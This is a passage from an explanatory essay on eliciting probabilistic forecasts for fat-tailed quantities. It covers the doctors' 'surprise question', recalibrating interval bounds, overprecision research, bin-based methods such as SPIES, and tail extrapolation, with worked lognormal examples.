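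The share of flagged patients who die depends on the overall death rate. Van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of the surprise question*, pooled 88,268 assessments and found a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74.0%. Suppose doctors with those rates assess 1,000 patients, of whom 250 will die within the year. They answer "not surprised" for 179 of the patients who will die and 195 of the 750 who will survive, so 48% of the patients they flag die. If only 50 of the 1,000 will die, the doctors flag 36 of them and 247 survivors, so only 13% of the flagged patients die.

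Surprising deaths also fall, from 11% of unflagged patients in the first group to 2% in the second, although the doctors are equally skilled and use the word "surprise" in the same way. The actual chance of a "surprising" event therefore depends on how common such events are among the cases, as well as on who is answering. A forecaster's record on routine software projects would be a poor guide to their surprise bounds for a new kind of reactor.

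It is also doubtful that doctors treat the surprise question as one about possibility. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) had 250 general practitioners in six European countries assess 20 invented patients. For each patient, the doctors answered the question and estimated the probability of death within a year. White and colleagues then looked for the probability above which each doctor always answered "not surprised".

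The average threshold was 49.8%. The typical doctor began to give some "not surprised" answers at about 33% and kept giving both answers up to 50%. A death with a 30% chance would therefore have surprised the typical doctor, whereas an analyst might assume that a surprise means a 1-in-20 chance.

Doctors also differed from one another. The standard deviation of the thresholds was 22.7 points, so thresholds of 27% and 73% were both fairly ordinary. Average thresholds ranged from 41% in the Netherlands to 57% in Italy, and older doctors tended to have higher ones. About 55% of the doctors were inconsistent, calling one patient's death unsurprising and another's surprising even though they had given the second a higher probability.

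Some doctors answer the surprise question more accurately than others. Gerlach, Weber and Schmidtmann (2025), in *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, followed 672 outpatients at a German cancer clinic. One doctor's answers matched the outcome for 74 of 79 patients. The other doctors' odds of a correct answer were between about an eighth and a half of that doctor's, after allowing for the type of illness, the aim of treatment and the time until death. Doctors anticipated 58% of deaths among patients with solid tumours and 23% among those with blood cancers, but in the fuller analysis the type of disease made no clear difference, while the doctor and the time until death did.

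### The second question and the opposite bound

The medical question is closely related to a surprise bound on survival time. If death within 12 months would surprise the doctor, the doctor's low bound is above 12 months. A second question is whether survival past 12 months would surprise the doctor. If it would, the high bound is below 12 months. If neither outcome would be a surprise, 12 months lies between the two bounds.

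Gupta and colleagues include one study, by Ermers and colleagues, that used both questions on 379 cancer outpatients. The counts they tabulate imply three groups with very different death rates:

| Doctors' answers | Patients | Died within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Death would be a surprise | 191 | 15 (8%) |
| Neither outcome would be a surprise | 105 | 42 (40%) |
| Survival would be a surprise | 83 | 61 (73%) |

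The first question alone would have grouped the 105 patients with the 83, for a combined death rate of 55%. Gupta and colleagues list an accuracy of only 0.34 for the second question, but they counted "not surprised" as a prediction of death, and on this question that answer predicts survival. As bounds, the doctors' answers were more reliable on the low side. Only 8% of the patients whose low bound was beyond 12 months died within 12 months, while 27% of those whose high bound was below 12 months were still alive at that point. The two percentages cover different patients, so this is only a rough comparison.

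Weijers, Veldhoven and colleagues (2018), in *Adding a second surprise question triggers general practitioners to increase the thoroughness*, tested both questions on a few Dutch doctors, using invented patients. Despite the title, doctors who answered both questions wrote slightly less thorough care plans than doctors who answered neither. The answers also show how much bounds can differ between people with the same information. All nine doctors said it would surprise them if a patient with terminal pancreatic cancer were alive after a year, but they disagreed about a younger patient with newly diagnosed colon cancer that had spread: three said death would surprise them, two said survival would, and three said neither would.

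The medical evidence gives good reason to think that surprise answers contain information, that people mean different things by the word, and that the low and high bounds need separate questions. These lessons should also apply to costs and dates, but the doctors' probability threshold should not. If the forecaster in the running example counted any outcome with less than a 1-in-3 chance as a surprise, their bounds would be 6.5 and 15.4 years, an interval with only a one-third chance of containing the outcome. At a threshold of 50%, both bounds would equal the median.

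People who give bounds on quantities presumably mean something rarer by "surprise", as the cinema expert evidently did. A doctor considering a yes/no outcome compares two possibilities, so the less likely one can come as a surprise even at 30%, whereas a forecaster considering dates has a whole range of them, many of which seem unremarkable.

A yes/no question also doesn't measure how far beyond a bound the outcome lies. If the doctor expected death within the year, a patient who lives 13 months and one who lives 15 years count as the same mistake. For a fat-tailed quantity, the size of the miss would matter a great deal. Doctors assess many patients and see the results within a year, while technology forecasters may wait decades for a handful of results.

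### Turning surprise bounds into a 90% interval

An analyst can use a forecaster's record to recalibrate their surprise bounds without settling what "surprise" means to them. Suppose 10 of 40 outcomes fell outside a forecaster's bounds. The bounds contained the outcome 75% of the time, so the analyst can treat them as a 75% interval, running from the 12.5% quantile to the 87.5% quantile. On a bell curve, those quantiles lie 1.15 standard deviations either side of the centre, while a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. To get a 90% interval, the analyst should therefore make the bounds 1.645 ÷ 1.15 = 1.43 times as wide.

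For a lognormal quantity, the analyst has to stretch the interval on the log scale. Suppose the forecaster now gives a median of 10 years and surprise bounds of 5 and 20. Each bound is a factor of 2 from the median, so the half-width in natural logs is 0.693. Multiplying by 1.43 gives 0.99, or a factor of 2.7, so the 90% interval runs from about 3.7 to 27 years. Stretching the distances in years instead would give an interval from 2.9 to 24 years, which is too early at both ends.

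The same answer of 5 to 20 years would imply a different 90% interval from a forecaster with a different record. Alpert and Raiffa's students had 38% of outcomes fall outside their astonishing values, so if they gave this answer, the interval would be about 2.7 to 37 years. The cinema expert had 5% fall outside, so the same answer would give about 5.6 to 18 years, slightly narrower than the bounds.

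The calculation assumes that the misses fall evenly on both sides. If 8 of the 10 were late and 2 were early, the low bound was already at the 5% quantile and needs no correction. The high bound was at the 80% quantile, so the upper half of the interval needs stretching by a factor of 1.95, and the interval becomes 5 to 39 years. Projects tend to finish late more often than early, so an analyst should count late and early misses separately.

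Forty outcomes also leave the miss rate quite uncertain. A forecaster who misses 10 out of 40 could have a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 13% to 41%, which would put the upper end of the corrected interval between 21 and 40 years. The correction also works only if the forecaster keeps answering the same way. A forecaster who hears that their bounds are too narrow may widen them, and the analyst would then be correcting the same error twice.

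The shape of the tail matters even more. The factor of 1.43 comes from the bell curve, on which the 95% quantile is fairly close to the 87.5% quantile. With a fatter tail, the probability falls more slowly, so the analyst has to go further out to leave only 5% beyond. The table keeps the 12.5% chance of arrival after 20 years and changes only the shape of the tail beyond that date. In the power laws, a lower tail exponent α means a fatter tail.

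| Tail beyond 20 years | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 27 years | 41 years |
| Power law, α = 2 | 32 years | 71 years |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 43 years | 164 years |

The analyst can't tell from a miss rate which row applies, because all three have the same share of outcomes beyond the bound. The size of each miss is more useful. Suppose five outcomes passed the forecaster's high bounds, by factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 6.5. A standard estimate of α is 1 divided by the average natural log of these factors, which is about 1.5. Without the last outcome it would be about 2.6, so one very late arrival largely determines how fat the tail appears. Until the forecaster has many more misses, an analyst would do well to treat the corrected 90% interval as a minimum and to be very doubtful of any 99% quantile calculated from it.

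## Asking for quantiles and intervals

An analyst who needs a 90% interval can ask for it directly instead of converting surprise bounds. But some versions of the question produce much narrower intervals than others, even when they mean nearly the same thing.

### One range or two bounds

The simplest version asks for a low and a high value such that the forecaster is 90% sure the outcome will fall between them. It doesn't specify how to split the remaining 10% between the two sides. For the forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, the central 90% interval runs from 1.9 to 52 years. But the narrowest range that holds 90% of the probability runs from about 0.4 to 36 years, and a forecaster who wanted to be precise could give that range in good faith. Almost all of the missing 10% lies above 36 years, so an analyst who took 36 years for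 the 95% quantile would think an arrival after 36 years about half as likely as the forecaster does.

Asking for each end separately removes the ambiguity. The questioner asks for a number of years that the forecaster is 95% sure the wait will not exceed, then for a number that the forecaster is 95% sure it will exceed. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared the two versions in an experiment described in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020). Some questions asked for a single 80% range, and others asked for a low bound and a high bound, each with 90% confidence. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, report that the true value fell inside 39% of the single ranges and 57% of the ranges built from separate bounds. If outcomes are normally distributed around the middle of the interval, the single ranges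 were about 40% as wide as they needed to be to contain 80% of outcomes, and the ranges built from separate bounds were about 62% as wide.

Soll and Klayman suggested that people who think about each bound in turn draw on more evidence than people who think about both at once. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found a similar effect when they asked one group for both ends of a range, a second for only the low end and a third for only the high end. The interval between the typical answers of the last two groups was wider than the first group's.

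### Adding the median

A three-point question asks for the median as well as the two bounds. When a belief is symmetric, the median adds little because it lies near the middle of the interval. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, use the midpoint in place of the best guess, but warn that this may fail when a quantity has a natural limit such as zero and the interval is lopsided. Costs, deaths and waiting times are quantities of this kind. The midpoint of 1.9 and 52 years is 27 years, nearly three times the forecaster's median.

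The third point also gives the analyst a rough check on the tail. In the running example, the upper bound is 5.2 times the median and the median is 5.2 times the lower bound. The two ratios are equal, as in any lognormal. If the upper ratio were much larger than the lower one, the late tail would be longer than a lognormal's, and a lognormal fitted to the median and lower bound would understate it.

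### Letting the forecaster state the confidence

All of these questions require people to fit the width of a range to a stated probability, which they seem to be bad at. Teigen and Jørgensen found that the width of people's ranges changed little with the confidence requested. Alpert and Raiffa's students gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles that missed almost as often as their 1% and 99% quantiles. Budescu and Du (2007), whose results Mandel and colleagues summarise, found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. Someone who gave the same interval at all three levels would produce this pattern. In the running example, a range from 3.5 to 28 years would be correct as a 70% interval and wrong at the other two levels.

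People partly know that their ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen's participants gave 90% intervals and then estimated that those intervals would contain the truth far less often, for example 50% of the time. This suggests letting forecasters choose a range first and then asking how likely it is to contain the truth.

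Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, turned this into a four-step method. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then states how likely the truth is to lie between the lowest and highest values. Epidemiologists, public health specialists, ecologists and biologists predicted rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. Across three studies with 79 experts in total, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. In the two studies that support a comparison, the four-step method reduced overconfidence more than a three-point question did. The estimated benefit was moderate, but its margin of error ranged from almost nothing to very large.

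The table applies these hit rates to the technology in the running example, assuming that the forecasters centre their intervals correctly and make them too narrow by the same proportion on each side.

| Source of the 80% interval | Hit rate | Interval | Chance of arrival after its upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range | 39% | 6.0 to 17 years | 31% |
| Two separate bounds | 57% | 4.5 to 22 years | 22% |
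| Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues' experts | 68% | 3.7 to 27 years | 16% |
| Calibrated forecaster | 80% | 2.8 to 36 years | 10% |

The experts' row comes from different people answering different questions, so we can't attribute all of the improvement over the first two rows to the method.

Experts using the four-step method state different levels of confidence, so the analyst also has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple conversion stretches the distance from the best guess to each bound in proportion to the confidence. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives a range of 4.3 to 23 years, a best guess of 10, and 60% confidence, which exactly matches their belief. To reach 90%, the analyst multiplies both distances by 90/60 and gets 1.5 to 30 years. But the forecaster thinks there is a 14% chance of arrival after 30 years, and their 95% quantile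 is 52 years. The conversion fails because probability accumulates more and more slowly towards the edge of a distribution, and because errors in waiting times are multiplicative. It would be only slightly off for a small step, such as from 75% to 80%. For a fat-tailed quantity, an analyst who wants a 90% interval would do better to ask the forecaster to widen the range until they are 90% sure of it.

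### Should the best guess come last?

The four-step method deliberately asks for the bounds before the best guess, and other procedures for consulting experts do the same. A forecaster who has just written "10 years" may start from that number and move outwards too little. *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018) adds that such a forecaster will stop at the first value that seems possible, which is at the inner edge of their uncertainty, when the bound belongs further out.

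The evidence for this worry is poor. Block and Harper, in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), found that people who wrote down a best guess first gave better calibrated intervals. Soll and Klayman found the same hit rates whether people gave the median before, between or after the bounds. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three online experiments with 550 participants. One group gave a best guess before the bounds and their confidence in them, and the other gave it last. The questions included some that nobody could look up, such as the share of other respondents who had petted a cat in the past three days. Order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests, and no difference to the calibration of the intervals.

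All the answers in those experiments were percentages, which can't exceed 100, so the result may not carry over to costs or delays, where a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, putting the bounds first takes no extra effort, so a questioner has no strong reason to avoid it.

Welsh and Begg avoid the starting point altogether. Their computer program begins with a range wide enough to hold any reasonable answer and draws two values from it at random. The person picks the one they think is closer to the truth and says how confident they are. The program repeats this many times, discarding the parts of the range that the choices rule out. In four experiments, the program greatly reduced overconfidence and improved best guesses compared with eight procedures in which people estimated the values directly.

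The opening range is the weak point for fat-tailed quantities. When a quantity has no natural limit, Welsh and Begg suggest using past values plus a margin. That may be enough for oil wells, but for pandemic deaths or the worst computing projects, the next record can be several times the last one. The program can't recover any part of the tail outside its opening range.

### What expertise changes

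Many interval experiments ask students about things they know little about, such as the gestation period of an elephant. Experts might do better, so McKenzie and colleagues compared 43 information technology (IT) professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Each group was expert on one set and novice on the other, so that differences in age or education would not be mistaken for effects of expertise.

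On questions with percentage answers, the experts' intervals were better centred on the truth than the novices', but also narrower. These effects cancelled out: the experts' intervals contained the true answer 44% of the time, against 41% for the novices, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts' intervals were still more useful, because they were closer to the truth and more precise.

On questions that asked for a number or an amount of money, the experts' intervals were again better centred but this time no narrower, and their hit rate was 43% against the novices' 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the scale of the numbers explains the different result. The true values averaged over 27 billion for the IT questions, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough. McKenzie and colleagues treat this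 as an exception of little theoretical importance, but it may be the more relevant result for forecasting fat-tailed quantities, which also spread over many orders of magnitude.

Other professionals have similar records. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Russo and Schoemaker in which managers in advertising, oil and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals about their own fields, and 40 to 60% of the intervals contained the true value. The 90% intervals of professional exchange-rate forecasters contained the rate 40 to 56% of the time, no better than those of well-informed amateurs. A group of auditors did much better, with 98% intervals that contained the true account balances 93% of the time. But the auditors had received detailed training in probability and could revise their answers, and they still missed more than three times as often as they should have.

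People expect experts to do much better than this. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to guess the results. The students guessed a hit rate of 48% for novices, which was close, and 75% for experts, which was far too high. People therefore tend to trust experts' upper bounds more than their record justifies. Russo and Schoemaker describe an American manufacturer that based the size of a new factory on its marketing staff's range of likely sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not keep up with demand.

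### Why the intervals are too narrow

People's intervals may be too narrow because they answer from a few remembered cases. Suppose a forecaster recalls n past projects and gives the shortest and longest durations as the interval. If those projects and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. The new one therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling above the interval and the same chance of falling below it, so the interval will contain its duration with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With three remembered projects that is 50%, about how often people's 90% intervals usually contain the outcome in laboratory studies. Reaching 90% would take 19 projects.

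Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed a fuller version of this idea in 2007. The idea would explain why asking for each bound separately helps, since a second search of memory may bring up new cases. Remembering six cases instead of three would raise the hit rate from 50% to 71%. It would also explain their 2004 finding that people judge ranges better than they produce them. The extremes of a small sample are usually too close together, but the share of the sample that falls inside a range chosen by someone else is correct on average. The advantage should shrink when people judge their own ranges, since the same remembered cases will mostly fall inside. Welsh and Begg mention an experiment by Ferretti and colleagues in which people both produced and judged ranges, with limited benefit.

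The formula holds for any continuous distribution, so under this account fat tails make misses larger but not more frequent. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a person taller than the tallest of three remembered people will exceed that height by about 7 centimetres on average. In the running example, a technology that takes longer than the longest of three remembered waits will take about 20 years longer on average.

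Even with better memory, people would still fail to allow for their own ignorance. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked about everyday quantities in American cities, such as incomes and commuting times. Commutes vary from person to person, and most people don't know the typical commute in a given city, so a good forecast has to be wide enough to cover both kinds of uncertainty.

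In one experiment, 480 people picked the range they thought was most common in a city, such as 15 to 29 minutes, and gave the chance that a randomly chosen case would fall in it. They said 41% on average, and the correct figure was 28%. Another 480 people estimated the share of cases in the most common range, whichever range that was. They said 42%, and the correct figure was 41%. People therefore had a good idea of how much the quantities varied but made almost no allowance for the chance that they had picked the wrong range.

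In two other experiments, Soll and colleagues told some participants the median or the most common range. This made their forecasts more accurate, but not narrower than those of people who had to guess. Taking the hint away halfway through didn't make people widen their forecasts. Reminding people of what they didn't know didn't work on average, because those who felt unsure of their choice gave lower probabilities but those who felt sure raised theirs.

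This omission would make the upper quantiles of a technology forecast too low. Suppose the times for such technologies vary with a log standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster is unsure of the median, with a log standard deviation of 0.75 around 10 years. The combined log standard deviation is the square root of 1² + 0.75², which is 1.25. The 95% quantile should then be 78 years instead of 52, and the 99% quantile 183 instead of 102, so the error from ignoring uncertainty about the median grows further into the tail.

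Noise in the bounds also lowers the hit rate. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals are the right width on average, but half are too narrow by 50% and half too wide by 50%. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the narrow intervals contain the outcome 59% of the time and the wide ones nearly 99%, so the overall hit rate is 79%. The wide intervals can't make up for the narrow ones, because widening a 90% interval can add at most ten points to its hit rate. Soll and Klayman concluded that noise explains some of the low hit rate, but that intervals are also too narrow on average.

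### Can narrow intervals be reasonable?

Yaniv and Foster proposed in the 1990s that people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative as well as right. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of between $480,000 and $520,000 over one of between $200,000 and $800,000, even though only the wider range contains the price. Feedback also encourages narrow ranges, because a listener can see at once whether a range is informative but needs many ranges, and sometimes years of waiting, to learn whether the speaker is calibrated.

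Dorst and Mandelkern argue that this is a sensible way to answer, not a failure of reasoning. Their best evidence is the gap between the formats. If people simply reported their beliefs, single ranges and pairs of bounds should give similar results. They don't, so answers to at least one of the questions must reflect something besides belief, and a low hit rate on that question doesn't prove that people are overconfident.

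The argument explains the gap well but doesn't explain all of the overprecision. McKenzie and colleagues told their participants to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the true value, so the participants knew that a 90% interval was supposed to be wide, yet about 24 missed. In several studies that McKenzie and colleagues cite, people's estimates of their own hit rates fell between the stated confidence and the actual hit rate. If someone gives 90% intervals and expects 60% of them to contain the true value, but only 45% do, they have narrowed the intervals partly on purpose, as Dorst and Mandelkern suppose, and partly by overestimating what they know.

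In the discussion of *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, a reply defending the paper's argument points out that most interval studies don't reward people for stating honest intervals, and that such rewards may be hard to design. Soll and colleagues asked participants for probabilities instead of ranges and paid them according to a proper scoring rule, which left them little reason to sound informative. Participants still overstated by 13 percentage points the chance that the true value fell in their chosen range.

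Even if a narrow range is reasonable between friends, it misleads an engineer who enters it in a model as a 90% interval. If its width depends on what the forecaster was trying to achieve, the engineer can't safely fix it with a standard correction either. The psychologist Jon Baron, in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), also thinks that no mathematical fix will work consistently, because the problem is psychological, but that changing how people approach the question might help a lot.

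### Quantiles of lognormal losses

Most of these experiments used trivia or percentages, but *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses* (Wang and Wang, 2021) tested a quantity with a long right tail. Participants studied lognormally distributed losses from past typhoons and gave quantiles for the loss from a future one. Their 50% intervals were too wide, mainly because they put the 75% quantile too high.

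This is the reverse of the usual finding, but it doesn't show that people overestimate extreme losses, because one typhoon in four should exceed the 75% quantile. Budescu and Du also found 50% intervals too wide and 90% intervals too narrow. Brown's participants, who also had past figures in front of them, still made their extreme ranges far too narrow. Park and Budescu, in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, say that the extreme quantiles people give generally lie too close to the centre. A forecaster can easily place the 75% quantile too far out and the 99% quantile too far in. Perhaps a few huge past losses raise people's estimates for a fairly bad typhoon without giving them any idea of one worse than the record.

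Small errors near the middle of a distribution can become large errors in the tail when analysts extrapolate. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives the correct median of 10 years but puts the 75% quantile at 25 years instead of 19.6. A lognormal curve through those two points has a log standard deviation of 1.36 and a 99% quantile of 236 years instead of 102. The 27% error in the 75% quantile has become an error of more than 130% in the 99% quantile. The same 27% error in the 95% quantile would have made the 99% quantile only about 41% too high.

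It is therefore better to ask for a quantile close to the part of the tail that matters, even though people tend to put such quantiles too near the centre. Asking for a middle quantile as well can expose this error. If a forecaster gives 10, 25 and 40 years for the 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, the 75% quantile implies a log standard deviation of 1.36 and the 95% quantile implies 0.84, so no lognormal fits all three. The analyst shouldn't simply draw a curve between the numbers, but can show the forecaster the mismatch and ask which number they would change.

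Wang and Wang also found that noise in their participants' answers made the judgements look more independent than they were. The participants had seen overlapping information, so their judgements should have been strongly correlated. An analyst who accepted the low correlations and combined the answers by Bayes' rule would get a forecast that was too narrow. In the running example, treating four forecasters who share the same belief as independent would halve the log standard deviation and cut the 95% quantile from 52 years to 23, even if all four had learned what they know from the same few projects.

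## Asking for the probability of fixed values or bins

In the fixed-value format, the questioner chooses the values and the forecaster gives the probabilities. This suits decisions that depend on one particular value. The electricity company whose old plant will last another 25 years mainly wants to know the chance that the new technology takes longer than that. The forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, would answer 18%.

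The questioner can ask about several thresholds one at a time, or divide the whole range into bins and ask for the probability of each. Separate threshold questions let forecasters contradict themselves, for example by giving a 10% chance of more than 20 years and a 15% chance of more than 50. Bins prevent this if the probabilities must add up to 100%. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, trace the bin method back to at least 1976 and note that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has for decades asked professional economists to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation.

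### From bins to quantiles

Suppose the questioner offers the forecaster five bins of ten years each and a sixth for anything longer. In whole percentages, the answers would be:

| Years until arrival | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 26% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Running total | 50% | 76% | 87% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

An analyst can estimate quantiles from the running total. It reaches 87% at 30 years and 92% at 40, so the estimated 90% quantile is about three-fifths of the way between them, at 36 years, which matches the forecaster's true value. The estimated 95% quantile is 50 years, close to the true 52.

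The method does worse at the low end. Half of the probability sits in the first bin, and the analyst has to assume that the forecaster spreads it evenly. The 5% quantile therefore falls a tenth of the way into the bin, at 1 year, when the forecaster's real figure is 1.9. Bins that widen by a roughly constant ratio, with edges at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, would suit a quantity like this better.

### The fat tail in the last bin

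The 99% quantile lies in the last bin, and the answers put no upper limit on it. The analyst has to assume a shape for the tail beyond 50 years, and that choice matters a great deal.

| Assumed shape of the tail beyond 50 years | 99% quantile | Average wait within the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 50 to 60 years | 58 years | 55 years |
| Lognormal (the forecaster's real belief) | 102 years | 83 years |
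| Power law, α = 2 | 112 years | 100 years |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 191 years | 300 years |

More bins would help, but some of them would have very small probabilities. This forecaster would put about 4% on 50 to 100 years, 1% on 100 to 200 and 0.1% on anything longer. Someone who answers in whole percentages would enter zero for the last bin.

A conditional question avoids the small probabilities. The questioner can ask for the chance that the technology takes more than 100 years, supposing it has not arrived after 50. This forecaster would say 20%. If it has not arrived after 100 years, they would give a 13% chance of more than 200. The answers also give information about the shape of the tail, because under a power law the chance that a wait doubles again stays the same however long it has already lasted (25% if α is 2), while under a lognormal it keeps falling.

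The questioner also has to choose a range that includes the outcome. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, describe an online calculator that Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, offered to help people decide whether to buy or rent a home. It accepted forecasts of house-price growth only between 0% and 100% a year. From 2007 to early 2010 average prices fell, at one point by 12% a year, so a user who had foreseen the fall could not have entered that forecast.

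### The SPIES method

Haran and colleagues proposed using bins to reduce overprecision. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), the forecaster sees the full range of possible values divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, so that the total is 100%. An algorithm then converts these probabilities into a 90% interval. It starts with the most probable bin, adds neighbouring bins until one more would take the total past 90%, and then adds the fraction of the next bin needed to reach 90%.

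Haran and colleagues expected this to work because people who state an interval directly may never think about extreme values, whereas people filling in bins have to consider every value, even if only to give it zero probability. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the true value in their three experiments.

| Quantity | Participants | SPIES | 90% interval | 5% and 95% quantiles |
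|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 88% | 74% | 74% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 74% | 29% | not asked |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% | not asked |

SPIES did better every time, but the near-perfect 88% is weaker evidence than it looks because all 103 people were forecasting much the same weather. The temperature on the relevant days was between 67°F and 73°F, and an unusual cold spell would have made most of them miss together. The election question is a better test because it had 16 different answers spread over the century. On that question, SPIES intervals still missed more than twice as often as they should have.

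The improvement came from wider intervals rather than better-centred ones. In the election experiment, the SPIES intervals were 36 years wide on average, and the directly stated ones were 18. The comparison with quantiles is less clear, because the quantile intervals in the Pittsburgh experiment were about as wide as the SPIES intervals but contained fewer outcomes. Haran and colleagues point out that a few people gave very extreme quantiles, which raised the average width, while the SPIES bins could not extend that far.

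The number of bins also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave some probability to about six of them, while people who saw ten gave some to about four. Doubling the number of bins increased the number people used by only about half, so their intervals were narrower. SPIES beat the direct question under every layout, but a forecaster's beliefs about the weather shouldn't depend on how the temperature range is divided into bins.

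Two details of the algorithm matter for fat tails. When the interval included an open-ended bin, Haran and colleagues treated that bin as 10°F wide, like the others. This is harmless for temperatures, but in the running example it would end the last bin at 60 years, as in the first row of the earlier table. The algorithm also looks for the interval with the fewest bins, not the central interval. With the ten-year bins, it starts with 0 to 10 years and works upwards until it has 90%, which gives 0 to 36 years. Like the narrowest 90% range, this interval leaves out the latest 10%, so for a skewed quantity it is safer to read both quantiles off the running total.

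### Does filling in bins make people less sure?

Haran and colleagues also suggested that SPIES changes how people think. In the election experiment, people who had used SPIES for the first eight presidents then gave ordinary 90% intervals averaging 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who had not yet used it. If this effect were reliable, a few minutes with bins would be an easy way to train forecasters.

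Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, saw a flaw in the main comparison by Haran and colleagues, who measured confidence by calculating an interval from the bins in one group but by asking for it directly in the other. Someone facing a row of empty bins may feel they should put something in most of them, even bins they think impossible. The calculated interval would then be wider even though the person was no less sure.

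To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants guessed, for example, the number of points a team would score in an upcoming game or the percentage of other participants who preferred pasta to pizza. Some then filled in bins, and a control group did not. Everyone rated their confidence in their guess from 1 to 9 and gave the chance that it was within a set distance of the truth. In one study, they could also bet a small bonus on their guess.

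Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier result, and in most of the studies where they checked, the intervals calculated from bins were wider than the intervals people stated. But people were already overconfident, and across ten studies, filling in bins usually made them slightly more confident and sometimes made no difference. According to a table in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, the control group in a study of American football thought their guesses had a 59% chance of being within five points, when the true figure was 39%. The group with bins thought 63%, when the true figure was 36%.

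In later studies, participants who only ticked the outcomes they thought possible were about as confident as the control group, while those who also assigned probabilities were more confident. Most people put more than half of their probability on the three bins nearest their guess, and seeing this may have persuaded them that the guess was good. Hu and Simmons also tried a version of the surprise question, asking people to rate how surprised they would be by each range of outcomes. This didn't reliably raise or lower confidence.

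Some direct evidence also suggests that people give probability to bins they consider impossible. In two studies of basketball, some participants first ticked the ranges they thought possible and then assigned probabilities. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a range they had not ticked. Some may have changed their minds or taken "possible" to mean "fairly likely", so this doesn't prove that the extra width is all artificial.

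The evidence is weaker for the training effect than for the wider intervals. Hu and Simmons tried to reproduce the effect with 1,915 people and could not. In the doctoral dissertation *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran had already found that it appeared under some conditions but not others. In one experiment, later intervals improved if participants had seen a set of values for a moderate time before using SPIES, but not if they had seen them very briefly or for very long.

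The main SPIES result still partly holds for someone who needs a forecast. Intervals calculated from bins are usually wider than stated intervals, and since stated intervals are too narrow, the extra width is usually an improvement whatever its cause. But some of that width may come from the choice of bins. If the questioner adds a bin for 100 to 200 years and people put 2% in it because it is there, the tail will look fatter without any new information about the technology.

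Hu and Simmons mostly measured the centre of the forecast. A participant can be too sure that a guess is nearly right and also put too much probability on remote outcomes, because the extra probability for both can come from the bins in between. Their studies are therefore good evidence that bins don't make people less sure of their best guess, but weaker evidence about the far tail.

Asking about fixed values doesn't remove overprecision. Moore and Schatz had people guess strangers' weights and give the chance that each guess was within ten pounds. The average answer was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. In a second experiment, people gave 25% and 75% quantiles, and the resulting 50% intervals contained the truth 66% to 69% of the time. Those intervals were too wide, though the results for 90% intervals are usually very different.

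### When the right answer is known

A forecaster's beliefs are normally hidden, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong belief or from a question that distorted the answer. Goldstein and Rothschild avoided this problem by controlling what people knew. They showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10 in quick succession, as if drawn from a bag of balls, and asked about the next 100 draws. One group built a bar chart by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Another stated quantiles in plain language, such as the value of the 90th ball if all 100 were lined up from smallest to largest.

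The bar chart group's quantiles were exactly right 49% of the time, against 26% for people who stated quantiles. The group's 80% ranges contained 82% of the values on average, compared with 48% for stated quantiles. Only about 40% of the people who stated quantiles gave all seven in the right order. Even after Goldstein and Rothschild discarded the people who didn't, the average error of the stated quantiles was 26% larger than with the bar chart.

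This suggests that people can know more about a distribution than their answers to quantile questions show. But every participant had seen a full sample, and no ball could have a number above 10. Forecasters of pandemics and new technologies have neither a full sample nor a known maximum, and the bar chart has no column for outcomes that nobody thought of.

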